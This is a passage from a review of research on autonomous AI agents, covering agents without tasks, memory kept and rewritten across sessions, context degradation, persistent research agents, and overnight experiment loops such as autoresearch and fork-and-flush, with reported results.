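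Results varied more between models than between prompts. The share of runs that produced something ranged from zero for Gemma-3-12B to 90% for Apertus-8B, although most of what Apertus wrote was boilerplate. When Kozachek and Srivastava repeated one condition, nine of the ten models kept their most common outcome. Wording could still change particular behaviours. In 60% of runs with records from a college, a small Qwen model wrote that it needed an instruction. Two rewordings of "Do what you want" changed that figure to 0% and 100%.

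Both experiments included Claude Sonnet 4. In Szeider's runs it studied itself every time, but when Kozachek and Srivastava gave it a folder of records, it typically read each file once, wrote a summary and stopped. A model's apparent interests therefore depend partly on the material available to it.

Two other projects suggest that training and instructions affect what agents do without a task. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) reports that an agent's self-chosen tasks followed the statistical patterns of its training, and that the agent chose the same task again if it had not recorded it. The six agents in *OpenLife* (2026) started with default instructions that called them personal assistants with "no independent goals" and encouraged silence when idle. They sent more messages on their own initiative after the researchers changed this framing.

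The agents in *Is this machine playing?* showed the richest activity. They had a simulated island with blocks, a rock and a ring. Over 30 hours, 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 built towers, drew patterns, invented sports and ran experiments. Their instructions described them as curious and easily bored, but five agents without that description did a similar range of things. Agents running GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 had the description but did much less, so the model seems to have mattered more than the persona in this case.

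Agents could also check whether they were right on the island. Six of them discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump flies much higher, which the island's designers had not known. One proposed that the block inherits the thrower's velocity and tested this by throwing while falling. As predicted, the block rose less than when thrown from the ground. Agents could still go wrong when they trusted a poor comparison. One attributed the ring's long flights to its aerodynamic shape, although the simulation has no air.

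### A shared goal and free choice of method

*The Station* (Chung and Du, 2025) presents a simulated research institute in which people choose the goal and the agents decide how to pursue it. The institute has rooms for experiments, private notes, public discussion and published papers. Five agents work there at a time, two running Gemini 2.5 Pro, two running Gemini 2.5 Flash and one running GPT-5. Time is measured in "ticks", and each agent takes one turn per tick. An agent leaves when it chooses to or when it reaches an age limit, such as 300 ticks. A new agent can then join its "lineage" and read its private notes.

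Chung and Du set the Station problems from mathematics, biology and machine learning, all with automatic scores:

| Problem | Station | Previous best |
|---|---|---|
| Packing 32 circles in a square (sum of radii) | 2.93957 | 2.93794 |
| Packing 26 circles in a square (sum of radii) | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |
| Combining gene-activity data from separate batches (score) | 0.5877 | 0.5867 |
| Predicting zebrafish brain activity (error, lower is better) | 0.02637 | 0.02662 |
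| Predicting properties of RNA | 66.3% | 63.4% |
| Solving Sokoban puzzles, without a model of the game | 94.9% | 91.1% |

The gains on RNA and Sokoban are large, but those on circle packing are below 0.1%. On the gene-activity problem, the Station beat the previous best on mouse data but did slightly worse on human data. It needed fewer than 5,000 test evaluations, compared with at least 130,000 for the earlier system. That count leaves out the computing the agents used to read, write and talk. Chung and Du compare the Station with other systems' published results, so the scores don't show how much the agents' freedom contributed.

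The gene-activity method shows how the agents used past work. A GPT-5 agent called Praxis II was stuck when it read a note in which its predecessor, Praxis I, observed that treating all data points alike could harm performance. Praxis II proposed mixing cells from different batches more freely where the data were dense and more cautiously where they were sparse. Thirteen ticks later it had the Station's best score, and other agents were still using its code more than 1,000 ticks after that. Chung and Du argue that such methods go beyond "simple recombinations" of what the models learned in training. But they also write that the agents borrowed density-awareness from another field, which makes the method combinational in Boden's sense. They found no earlier use of density-awareness for this purpose.

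People still chose each problem, wrote the evaluator, set time limits and usually supplied a simple method as a starting point. A separate model reviewed the agents' papers, and another fixed errors in their code. New agents could not see other lineages' work for their first 50 ticks, to keep agents from all converging on one approach too early.

If the best score had not improved for, say, 100 ticks, the Station also automatically instructed the agents to reread the archive, abandon the leading method and start again from something simpler. After this instruction went out at tick 477, one agent thought of making the signal for a position in an RNA sequence depend on the neighbouring letters. Another agent developed the idea into the winning RNA method by tick 577.

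Chung and Du also ran an "Open Station" with no goal and most of these supports turned off. The agents could still run code and save files, and their instructions read, "There is no task, no mandate, and no user." Five models took part for 700 ticks. The lineage running Claude Opus 4.1 became the group's philosopher and the GPT-5 lineage its engineer, much as Szeider's results would suggest. Consciousness became the agents' main theme, and agents in two further Open Stations also converged on it.

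The agents noticed that the same action used different numbers of tokens at different times. This happened because each agent's context also received other agents' public messages, whose length varied. But the agents decided that the Station was alive and that the token use reflected its "metabolism". They made a ritual of letting only one agent be active per tick. Token use fell because there were fewer messages to receive, and the agents took this as proof. None of them challenged the belief, and Chung and Du attribute this partly to training that makes models agreeable. Comparing token use with the length of the incoming messages could have separated the two explanations.

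## What an agent can carry from one session to the next

What an agent keeps from earlier work can help or mislead it. In the Station, one agent found the best method for a problem after reading a note by its predecessor. In the Open Station, agents came to share a belief in a "metabolism" that did not exist. The delivery firm's agent could go wrong in three ways.

An agent can lose information between sessions, as it did at 02:00, when the harness no longer loaded the note about postcodes and the agent repeated a failed experiment. It can also keep false information. If a note gave the best total as 9,600 km instead of 9,900 km, the agent would reject a new program that reached 9,700 km, even though that would be an improvement. Finally, it can over-apply true information. Grouping parcels by postcode lengthened the routes on the firm's 50 days, but it may not do so in another city, and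 an agent that assumed it would do so there would never try the method.

These failures need different remedies. Keeping the original records guards against loss, and checking notes against those records can expose false notes. Neither stops an agent from applying an accurate note too broadly. To avoid that, the agent has to know when the lesson holds.

### Preparing before the question arrives

Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, proposed a use for idle time. Many requests consist of a context *c*, such as a set of documents or a program, and a question *q* about it. The context is often available long before the question, but a model normally does all its reasoning while the user waits. In sleep-time compute, the model first works on *c* alone and writes a version, *c*′, with inferences that may be useful later. When the question arrives, the model answers from *q*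 and *c*′, using fewer tokens than it would with *c*.

The method leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model can use a command up to ten times to replace the stored text with a new version. Without new evidence, rewriting the text adds no information about the world, but it lets the model do some of the work in advance.

Lin and colleagues tested this by splitting existing mathematics problems in two, usually just before the final question. Stateful GSM-Symbolic contains 7,500 school-level word problems, and Stateful AIME contains 60 problems from a difficult American competition. In one AIME problem, Alice and Bob take turns removing either 1 or 4 tokens from a stack of *n*, and whoever takes the last token wins. Alice goes first. The task is to find how many values of *n* up to 2024 let Bob force a win. A model can work out from the rules alone that Bob can do so exactly when *n* leaves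 a remainder of 0 or 2 after division by 5. Once it receives the question, it only has to count those values, of which there are 809.

On both sets, the prepared models matched the accuracy of unprepared ones while using about a fifth as many tokens after the question arrived. Further preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on Stateful GSM-Symbolic and 18% on Stateful AIME. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and one of them, OpenAI's o1, gained little on AIME. On Stateful GSM-Symbolic, models that could spend many tokens on the answer did slightly better without preparation, perhaps because the prepared context, *c*′, contained distracting inferences.

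The fivefold saving excludes the tokens spent on preparation. To calculate the total cost, Lin and colleagues assumed that a token produced while a user waits costs ten times as much as one produced in idle time. Under that assumption, preparation cut the average cost per question by a factor of up to 2.5 when there were ten questions about the same context.

Preparation is worthwhile only if it helps with enough questions. As an invented example, suppose an answer takes 1,000 tokens without preparation and 200 with it, the preparation takes 20,000 idle-time tokens, and each answering token counts as ten idle-time tokens. One question then takes the equivalent of 10,000 idle-time tokens without preparation and 22,000 with it. Ten questions take 100,000 without preparation and 40,000 with it. Preparation gives the lower total from the third question onward.

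The gain from preparation also depends on how predictable the question is. Lin and colleagues measured predictability by the probability that another language model, Llama 2, assigned to each question given its context. When they sorted the word problems into five groups by this measure, the advantage of preparation grew with predictability.

One of the most predictable questions was about Yusuf's grape field. The context gives the field's size, the number of grapes per unit of area and the time between harvests, and the question is how many grapes he can harvest in two years. A model can calculate the yearly harvest of 1,305 grapes while idle, then double it when the question arrives. In one of the least predictable questions, two people have 199 minutes to walk to a grocery store but have already wasted 48 minutes getting coffee, a detail in the question that nothing in the context suggests.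 The predictable questions also tended to be simpler, so predictability may not explain the whole difference.

In later work, *Anticipate and Learn* (2026) describes an agent that forecasts a user's needs and spends idle time gathering material for the most promising ones. Its test uses 200 scenarios with "predictable need chains", which suit the method. Needs may be harder to predict in an investigation, because the next useful question can depend on an experiment the agent has not yet run.

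In *Can an LLM dream?*, Zou (2026) tried to reproduce a published result for sleep-time compute. Preparation raised accuracy from 19% to 31%, compared with a rise from about 5% to 36% in the original. This is weak confirmation because more than 40 of the 100 requests in each condition timed out or failed.

### Ten nights of rewriting

Zou's main experiment tested what happens when an agent rewrites its memory every night. It was inspired by Erik Hoel's theory that dreams distort the day's events to stop the brain from learning them too literally. If something similar holds for AI agents, they might learn more general lessons from a distorted record of the day.

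The agent, Claude Opus 5.5, acted as a personal assistant for ten simulated days, each with 130,000 tokens of conversation. Every night it read the day's transcript and its existing memory, then added, updated or merged items. The next morning it had only the memory, not the transcript. The memory's size limit rose from 19,500 tokens after the first night to 117,000 after the tenth. By then the agent had seen 1.3 million tokens, so it could keep about 9% of them.

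Zou ran ten conditions on three different conversation histories, which makes 30 runs. After the last night, the agent answered 84 questions about each history, and 22 of these required facts from more than one conversation. Four of the conditions show the main result:

| What happened each night | Correct answers, all questions | Correct answers, several conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| No rewrite, only the latest text kept | 14% | 0% |
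| Rewrite from the true transcript | 76% | 71% |
| Rewrite with details falsified in 40% of turns | 60% | 45% |
| Rewrite with random text in 40% of turns | 76% | 73% |

The difference between 14% and 76% shows how much a rewrite can preserve when space is short. But the condition without a rewrite was crude. It kept only the most recent text, and even on the last night the limit was smaller than a single day's conversation. An agent that could search the full transcripts might have done much better without rewriting anything.

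To falsify details, Zou either had a model swap or invent names, numbers and other facts, or replaced a whole turn with one from an earlier day. In one case, a question about which US state produces the most peaches was changed to ask about cherries. For the random text, Zou used whole passages from *Moby-Dick* or scattered words from it through a turn.

The agent flagged random text much more often than falsified details. In one run with random text in 40% of turns, its memory contained 112 notes marking material as corrupted, and no text from the novel. The instructions had not warned it about corruption. In one run with falsified details, its memory contained only one such note.

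A likely reason is that a model trained on vast amounts of text can recognise a passage about whaling as out of place in a conversation about a wedding, but has no comparable knowledge of the user's private life, so a false wedding date looks as plausible as the true one. The agent later treated the stored date as fact, and nothing in the note marked it as doubtful.

The agent often stored the error even when the correct answer was also available. Many answers appeared in several turns, so Zou looked at questions for which at least one of these turns was intact. The agent answered 79% of these questions correctly when the other turns contained random text, but only 40% when they contained false details. The instructions for the nightly rewrite may have contributed, because they told the model to keep the newer version when something had changed, and a contradiction between two turns can look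 like a change. Zou used the same instructions throughout, so the experiment cannot show how much they mattered.

The distortions did not make the lessons more general either. Each history included 12 facts that should have changed how the assistant helped, such as that the user never had more than 15 minutes at a time. In unfamiliar kinds of task, the agent acted on 53% of these facts with a clean rewrite and 36–44% with corrupted transcripts. The results varied widely between histories, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed, and Zou tested only one model.

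### When the rewriting itself does the damage

In Zou's experiment, the false details came from outside. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that a model can also spoil a memory built from correct material (*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*). They used ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 puzzles in one set without a memory. They then had it draw lessons from the correct solutions to those same puzzles, updating the lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it drew its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19.

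The fall from 100% probably exaggerates the typical damage, because the researchers had selected puzzles the model could solve. On a larger set of 33 puzzles, run ten times, average accuracy was 58.5% without a memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten.

To find out which part of the process caused the harm, Zhang and colleagues limited what the model could do at each update:

| What an update could do | Accuracy |
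|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add or delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the original solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Rewriting the lessons caused much of the damage, because each new version replaced evidence that a later update could have used. Letting the model see its earlier lessons also did harm, probably because mistakes in them influenced the new ones. Even the best set of lessons did worse than the original solutions, so the model lost some information when it first summarised those solutions.

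Newer agents with full control of their own memory had a similar problem. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without a memory. With one, its score rose to 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%. That was still above its starting score, so the memory had not become useless.

These results differ from Zou's, in which nightly rewriting raised recall from 14% to 76%, because the agents had different alternatives to rewriting. Zou's agent would otherwise have lost almost everything from earlier days, whereas the agents in Zhang and colleagues' comparison could keep the original solutions. Zhang and colleagues accept that agents cannot rely on original records alone, because the records grow without limit. A long campaign will eventually need summaries, but it can keep the records on disk and let the agent return to them.

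Deleting a false lesson may not get rid of it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle called error reproduction. An agent acts on a false lesson and stores a record of what it did. Later, the agent draws lessons from that record and may arrive at the same false lesson again, even if someone has deleted the original. Wang and colleagues found associations between old and new lessons that fit this account but cannot prove that one caused the other.

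Wang and colleagues propose that an agent keep records of its past tasks but not the lessons it draws from them. For each new task, the agent retrieves records of similar tasks, writes guidance if it seems worthwhile, uses it once and discards it. They compared eight methods on simulated household, shopping and science tasks, using three models. In all nine combinations of model and task, their method beat a memory of stored lessons, and in seven it was the best of the eight. But an agent's false beliefs can still influence the records, because the records include what it did while it held those beliefs.

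Another approach is to store experience in the model's weights. *Sleep-Time Training* (2026) defines this as an overnight update that uses the day's interactions to improve performance on unseen future tasks. In *Language Models Need Sleep* by Sangyun Lee and colleagues (not the machine dreaming paper of the same name), a model moves recent context into a set of fast-changing weights before clearing its working memory. Longer "sleep" improved results, especially on problems that needed deeper reasoning, but most of the tests were artificial. Storing experience in weights avoids the need to fit old notes into a context window, but the model can still learn plausible falsehoods.

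### Why not keep a single session running?

An agent that never ended its session would not need to hand over notes, but *Enabling Long-Horizon Systems Research*, a post from June 2026, argues that an agent's reasoning degrades as its context window fills up. The post calls this limit the "coherence ceiling". Engram, the system it presents, therefore uses a series of agents, each starting with an empty context. Before finishing, an agent saves its code, results and logs in an Archive. It also adds a short account of what it tried, what failed and why to a Research Digest. The next agent reads the Digest first and looks up details in the Archive as needed.

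The main test was to copy a large dataset from one cloud data centre to several others as cheaply as possible, using intermediate points where they avoid expensive links. The best published method by human experts cost $626. In one run, Engram had reached $772 when an agent tried recasting the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a standard mathematical form that existing software can solve. The cost rose to $1,104, and a further attempt found no improvement. A later agent read why its predecessors had chosen this approach, simplified the program and cut the cost to $644. A search that kept only the best-scoring code would probably have dropped the idea when the cost rose to $1,104.

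The notes preserved this idea, but it came from the instructions for this run. *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (Karimi, Noorbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the instructions told the agents to treat the task as an optimisation problem and then approximate it. One Engram run without that hint still found a program of this type, at a cost of $623.

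Karimi and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. A single agent reached an average cost of $902, and one that summarised its older context reached $765. A series of fresh agents that passed on only their best code reached $700, and the full Engram reached $662. The fresh agents therefore achieved $202 of the $240 improvement without a Digest or an Archive. This supports using fresh contexts, but it does not prove that the single agent's reasoning had degraded. That agent also ran fewer meaningful experiments, so it may simply have stopped too early.

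Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied how long sessions fail by giving four models difficult questions that required many web or document searches. The models often gave up or offered an uncertain wrong answer long before they ran out of context. On one set of web questions, Qwen3.5 did this in 53.4% of runs, and telling it to keep searching only reduced the figure to 53.0%. Among runs of similar length, these failures were generally more common when more of the earlier steps had led nowhere.

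Passing parts of the search to helper agents, which returned only summaries, raised Qwen3.5's accuracy on these questions from 35% to 54% and the average number of tool calls from 22 to 57. Xia and colleagues conclude that a shorter context helps because the model keeps searching instead of giving up. One therefore cannot credit all of the improvement to clearer reasoning.

Shortening the context can also make an agent less reliable. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an automatic summary that deleted four facts an agent had already verified, leaving it to guess. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on tasks in which each step depends on earlier ones, such as keeping track of several account balances. As the tasks grew longer, accuracy fell faster when the models saw only a shortened history. Mittal concludes that the number of dependent steps,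 not the length of the context, causes the decline. The tasks were artificial and the models small or old by the standards of 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents.

The two results are compatible if the content of a context matters more than its length. Xia and colleagues' agents benefited when they could no longer see failed searches, while Mittal's models needed the intermediate results that the shortening removed. This also fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that padding a prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by fewer than four points. An agent starting a new session needs to leave behind the clutter of failed attempts but keep the reasons they failed, which is roughly what Engram's Digest is for.

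### Five research agents with and without a past

None of these experiments directly shows whether past research makes an agent better at new research. Remembering a fact is also easier than using it. Sheverev and colleagues point out that systems with near-perfect scores on recall tests can drop to 40–60% when a task requires using the same facts.

In November 2026, Qin, Deng and colleagues tested this in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. They built on the programmer Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, a loop in which an agent edits a program, tests it and keeps or discards the change. Five agents worked through nine families of three to five related tasks each, such as forecasting electricity demand or finding a formula that fits a set of data. Each task normally lasted 30 minutes.

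Every agent did the tasks in two ways. In the persistent runs, it resumed the same session with all its files and conversation history. In the reset runs, it started each task with a new session and an empty workspace. Qin and colleagues compared the two kinds of run on 32 tasks, leaving out the first task in each family because it has no earlier work to draw on.

An agent could submit several solutions during a task. After the run, the researchers scored them all on hidden data, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their main measure of search, which this section calls the search score, was the average of the best score so far over the time allowed:

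*U* = (1/*B*) ∫₀^*B* best(*t*) d*t*

Here *B* is the time budget, and best(*t*) is the highest score of any solution submitted by time *t*, or zero if the agent has not yet submitted a valid one. Suppose a reset agent submits its only solution after 15 of 30 minutes and scores 0.8. Its best score is zero for half the time and 0.8 for the rest, so *U* is 0.4. A persistent agent submits a solution that scores 0.7 after 6 minutes and another that scores 0.8 after 18 minutes. Its *U* is (12 × 0.7 + 12 × 0.8)/30 = 0.6. Qin and colleagues multiply differences in *U* by 100, so the persistent agent leads by 20 points, although both agents end with equally good solutions.

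The actual results looked much like this example:

| Agent | First valid solution, reset | First valid solution, persistent | Gain in search score | Gain in final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.3 min | 7.7 min | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 18.7 min | 9.5 min | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 min | 8.4 min | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 8.5 min | 6.1 min | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.1 min | 7.7 min | +7.5 | −0.9 |

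After a quarter of the time, the persistent agents' best solutions led the reset agents' by an average of 24.0 points. The lead fell to 15.7 points after half the time, 6.5 after three-quarters and 1.2 at the deadline.

Qin and colleagues also measured progress after the first valid solution by subtracting that solution's score from all later scores. Persistence gave the agents an earlier start and sometimes a better first solution, but by this measure it did not help any of them improve on that solution.

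Only Sonnet 4.6 ended with a clearly higher final score than in the reset runs. The other agents' final scores differed by less than one point. Most of Sonnet's gain came from two of the nine families, with increases of 41.2 points in formula-finding and 18.5 in energy forecasting, compared with an average of 1.2 across the other seven. Sonnet also had the lowest final scores in the reset runs, so it had the most room to improve.

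Some of the smaller gains in search score could be due to chance. Qin and colleagues repeated the full comparison only for GPT-5.6-Sol, and its gain varied by up to 7.14 points between repeats, more than its average gain of 6.1. The advantage for Sonnet and Kimi is much larger, and all five agents led after a quarter of the time and again after half, so the early lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

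The study provides less evidence about long campaigns. No agent did more than five tasks in a row in the main experiment, and a session of two and a half hours is short compared with the work described elsewhere in this field. In an additional test with one run at each length, GPT-5.4 did two, four or six tasks before a final weather-forecasting problem. Its first solution to that problem was better than a fresh agent's in all three runs, but its final solution was not better in any of them.

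### Do the notes have to be about the same subject?

A persistent session contains old code, conversations and habits as well as lessons about the subject. To separate the lessons from the rest, Qin and colleagues ran the energy-forecasting tasks again with a new session each time. Agents could pass information between tasks only through "insight cards", on which they had recorded claims, evidence, recommended actions and the conditions under which these might fail. Some agents received matched cards from earlier tasks in the same family, some received shuffled cards from unrelated tasks, and some received no cards.

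Matched cards raised Sonnet's final score by 14.7 points compared with no cards, and shuffled cards raised it by 14.9. For GPT-5.4, the gains were 5.0 and 4.8 points. Matched cards made almost no difference to the final scores of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. Where cards helped, their subject hardly mattered. They may have helped by passing on general habits, such as how to check a forecast, or by prompting the agents to work more carefully. Four tasks per agent are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

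The cards' subject did affect the first solution. Matched cards improved it by 2.6 to 5.9 points over shuffled ones for three of the four agents, but worsened it by 2.9 for Sonnet. Matched cards did not reliably improve the search. They lowered the search score for the same three agents, by as much as 27.3 points for GPT-5.6-Sol, and raised it by 25.6 for Sonnet.

In a solar power forecasting task, matched cards worked as hoped. They suggested modelling a repeating cycle first and then the remaining errors. The agent wrote that it was "not assuming it transfers", checked the new data and found a cycle of a different length, so it kept the general approach but changed the cycle length. Its first solution had an error of 0.54, compared with 1.41 for an agent with shuffled cards, and its final error was 0.41, compared with 0.48.

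### True lessons in the wrong place

On another energy task, similar cards narrowed Sonnet's search. Given 21 matched cards, it concluded that they described "this exact dataset" and that a certain type of correction model had given the best known result. It built such a model within 9.2 minutes and ended with an error of 0.588. With 21 shuffled cards, Sonnet took 21.4 minutes to produce a valid model, but it explored more widely and reached an error of 0.543. With no memory at all, it reached 0.538. Qin and colleagues call this narrowing "anchoring". The old result may have been accurate for the earlier data, but the agent wrongly treated it as settling the new task.

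Zhang and colleagues found that summaries can encourage this mistake, because a model rewriting a lesson can strip out the conditions under which it applies. In a simulated household, for example, picking up an object and putting it somewhere is the correct procedure for one type of task, but a similar task requires cleaning the object first. If the lesson is stored without the type of task it came from, an agent may follow it in the second task and skip the cleaning. Sheverev and colleagues argue that a memory for research should store a claim with its evidence and the conditions in which it holds, which would make such mistakes easier to notice.

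The clearest case of over-application in Qin and colleagues' study began with a sensible response to a failure. Opus 5 started a long series of tests before saving any solution, ran out of time, and had nothing to submit. It then wrote itself a rule to save a valid solution within about three minutes, "before any tuning", and to set limits on later experiments.

On the next task, Opus 5 followed the rule in the persistent run. It trained a small model on part of the data, made only two valid attempts and scored 0.978 out of 1. In the reset run, without the rule, it made eight attempts, combined 11 neural networks and scored 0.998. Other programs were using the same computer during these runs, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. The rule prevented another empty submission, but the agent applied it so cautiously that it explored little in the remaining time. Qin and colleagues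 suggest recording, with such a rule, the circumstances that led to it and when to revise it. Here, the rule could have included an instruction to spend the remaining time on more ambitious experiments once the agent had secured a valid solution.

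## Overnight experiment loops: what more computing buys

In Qin and colleagues' comparison, each task lasted about half an hour. When a program can score every attempt automatically, an agent can keep experimenting overnight or for weeks. Much of the evidence on the benefits of the extra time and computing comes from autoresearch and similar systems. Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released autoresearch in March 2026.

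### One editable file and five minutes per experiment

Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, has an agent improve the training of a small language model. Three files matter:

- `prepare.py` prepares the training text and contains the evaluator. The agent must not change it.
- `train.py` defines the model and how it learns, in about 630 lines of code. The agent may change anything in this file, but no other file.
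- `program.md` contains the agent's instructions, which a person writes and revises.

The agent edits `train.py`, trains the model for five minutes and reads the score, which is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unfamiliar text. If the score falls, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the previous version and tries something else.

The agent can run about 12 five-minute experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night. The fixed time makes a big, slow model and a small, fast one directly comparable, but Karpathy notes that it also ties the results to the hardware. A faster chip fits more training into five minutes, so a different model may score best on it. The score also can't show what would happen in a longer training run, where a model that learns quickly at first may fall behind.

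VentureBeat reports that Karpathy's agent ran 126 experiments in one night and cut the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, or 2.8%. In a two-day run, it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together, these cut a larger model's "time to GPT-2" from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, an 11% gain on a project Karpathy had thought well tuned. Karpathy (2025) defines "time to GPT-2" in *nanochat* as the time a machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs) needs to train a model that outscores GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a standard set of tests.

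On the *nanochat* leaderboard, people cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 from 3.04 to 2.02 hours between 29 January and 4 March 2026. Their largest single improvement, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, came from changing the training text. Autoresearch fixes the training text in the file that the agent must not edit, so its agent could not have found that improvement however many nights it ran.

Another drawback of running hundreds of experiments against one evaluator is that scores vary a little by chance, so an agent that keeps every improvement also keeps some lucky results. If chance gives the scores a standard deviation of 0.001 and the agent tries 100 changes that do nothing, the luckiest will look about 0.0025 better than average. VentureBeat quotes a user who asked whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the text used for scoring. The worry has some basis. In one run,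 Karpathy's agent kept a change that raised the learning rate gradually at the start of training, but the gain did not reproduce in the 126-experiment run. The 11% gain is better evidence of a real improvement, because a lucky result on a small model would not normally carry over to a larger one.

### Old tuning under a new name?

Some critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, a family of methods that companies have used for years to test model designs and settings automatically. Kahn explains in *The Karpathy Loop* (2026) that those methods tend to choose the next test by random variation or an evolutionary algorithm. Karpathy replied that one of them, neural architecture search, was far weaker than his system, because his agent is a language model that writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can use the internet.

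The agent's default behavior partly supports the critics. Garry's List, a commentary site, reproduces Karpathy's chart of a run with 83 experiments and 15 kept changes. Most of the listed changes adjust existing settings, such as halving the amount of text the model processes in each training step.

In the online discussion of *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch*, posted by hopechong (2026), Karpathy conceded that without more specific instructions the agent seemed to fall back on something like ordinary tuning. For a second round, he had told it to look for ideas in a related project, modded-nanoGPT. The agent then produced new pieces of model design as well as more tuning, and the time to GPT-2 fell again, from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. The instruction had changed the kind of idea the agent tried, although the new ideas came from other people's work.

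### How a good idea gets lost

Keep-or-discard is a form of greedy hill climbing. The search accepts a step only if it improves the score, so it stops wherever no single step helps, even if a much better solution lies two steps away.

As an invented example, suppose a wider model would score better, but only with a lower learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step changes the model:

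| Width | Learning rate | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 0.980 |
| Wider | Present | 0.986 |
| Present | Lower | 0.983 |
| Wider | Lower | 0.965 |

The agent widens the model, sees the score get worse and discards the change. Later it lowers the learning rate and discards that change for the same reason. As long as it changes one thing at a time, it will never reach 0.965, no matter how many nights it runs.

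Testing combinations solves this, but the time required grows quickly. With 20 possible changes, an agent can test each one alone in 100 minutes. Testing all 190 pairs would take almost 16 hours, and testing all 1,140 sets of three would take 95 hours. A language model has an advantage over blind search because it may have learned that wider models often need lower learning rates. It can then widen the model and lower the learning rate in a single edit, which Autoresearch allows. An agent can also keep a promising idea despite a worse score, as Engram's agents did in the data-copying test.

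SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on computing clusters, gave an autoresearch agent 16 GPUs instead of one. In eight hours, the agent ran about 910 experiments and improved the score from 1.003 to 0.974. The agent began testing grids of 10 to 13 combinations at a time, which can reveal pairs like the one in the table. According to SkyPilot, it reached the same best score nine times faster than an agent with one GPU.

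Using sixteen GPUs for a ninth of the time still takes about 1.8 times as much computing as using one GPU for the full time, so the larger cluster mainly saved time. An agent with one GPU could have run the same grids one experiment after another, but tended not to.

### Separate runs, separate plateaus

Identical agents can get stuck in different places. In *Fork-and-Flush*, a Microsoft Research paper from October 2026, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues started eight independent runs of the same model on one programming problem, all from the same starting point. The runs went long stretches without improving and ended with best scores between 68.3 and 100.0. Considerably more computing did not close the gaps.

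Cai and colleagues tested whether the runs were pursuing different ideas by having a language model judge which of two submitted programs took an approach more like that of a third. The model compared rewritten descriptions of the programs so that shared code would not make them look alike. The researchers used these judgments to draw a two-dimensional map for each of five tasks. The maps agreed with 85% of the judgments held back for testing, compared with 50% for guessing and 56% for a rule based only on which run had produced each program.

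On the map, programs from the same run mostly stay in one region, which Cai and colleagues call an "idea basin". The map depends on a language model's measure of similarity, so the differences in score are stronger evidence. Both suggest that an agent can spend most of a long run refining the approach it chose early on.

The remedy combines two operations. Forking copies the agent's files to several new agents, lets them continue separately and keeps the one with the best score. Flushing gives the new agents those files but an empty conversation, so that the old line of reasoning does not pull them back to the same ideas. In the main experiment, the method divided the budget like this:

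1. Four agents start from nothing, each with about 6% of the budget, and the best becomes the leader.
2. The leader works alone until the run has used 33% of the budget.
3. Four new agents continue from the leader's files, again with about 6% each, and the best becomes the new leader.
4. That leader works alone until 66% of the budget is gone. Four more agents then branch off, and the best of them uses what remains.

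Only about 46% of the budget therefore goes to the line of work that the method keeps, and the rest goes to nine agents whose work it discards.

Cai and colleagues compared this with a single uninterrupted run and with the best of four separate runs on a quarter of the budget each. One full budget bought model use worth roughly 60 to 1,000 dollars, depending on the task, and the longest runs took 107 hours. These are average scores for six of the 13 tasks, where higher is better:

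| Task | Single run | Best of four | Fork-and-flush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the best order for a hidden scoring rule | 24.60 | 26.23 | 49.52 |
| Programming-contest problem AHC014 | 23.71 | 20.66 | 57.46 |
| Tracing a groundwater contaminant to its source | 64.62 | 76.45 | 85.85 |
| Packing shapes made of squares | 88.56 | 90.73 | 94.41 |
| Packing spheres | 43.87 | 43.76 | 44.94 |
| Code-breaking challenge | 155.3 | 141.14 | 144.60 |

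Fork-and-flush had the best average on 12 of the 13 tasks. With scores on every task rescaled to a 0–1 range, it averaged 0.78, compared with 0.54 for the best of four and 0.47 for the single run. The rescaling hides how much the gains varied. The score on the ordering task doubled, while sphere packing improved by only 2.4%.

On the code-breaking challenge, a single long run beat both methods that split the budget. Fork-and-flush is still greedy, although it takes bigger steps. A branch has to produce good results within about 6% of the budget, so the method can discard an approach that needs longer.

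Each half of the method helped on its own. On the 11 tasks where the researchers tested them separately, emptying the conversation raised the rescaled average from 0.45 to 0.55, forking raised it to 0.57, and the two together raised it to 0.71. All the agents already summarised their conversations from time to time, but this had not stopped them from sticking to their early choices.

In one run on the shape-packing task, three of the four new agents stayed with the leader's approach. The fourth agent's first submission moved 43 units on the map. After the first quarter of the budget, no single run moved more than 4.4 units between submissions. The run with the new agents finished at 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for single runs.

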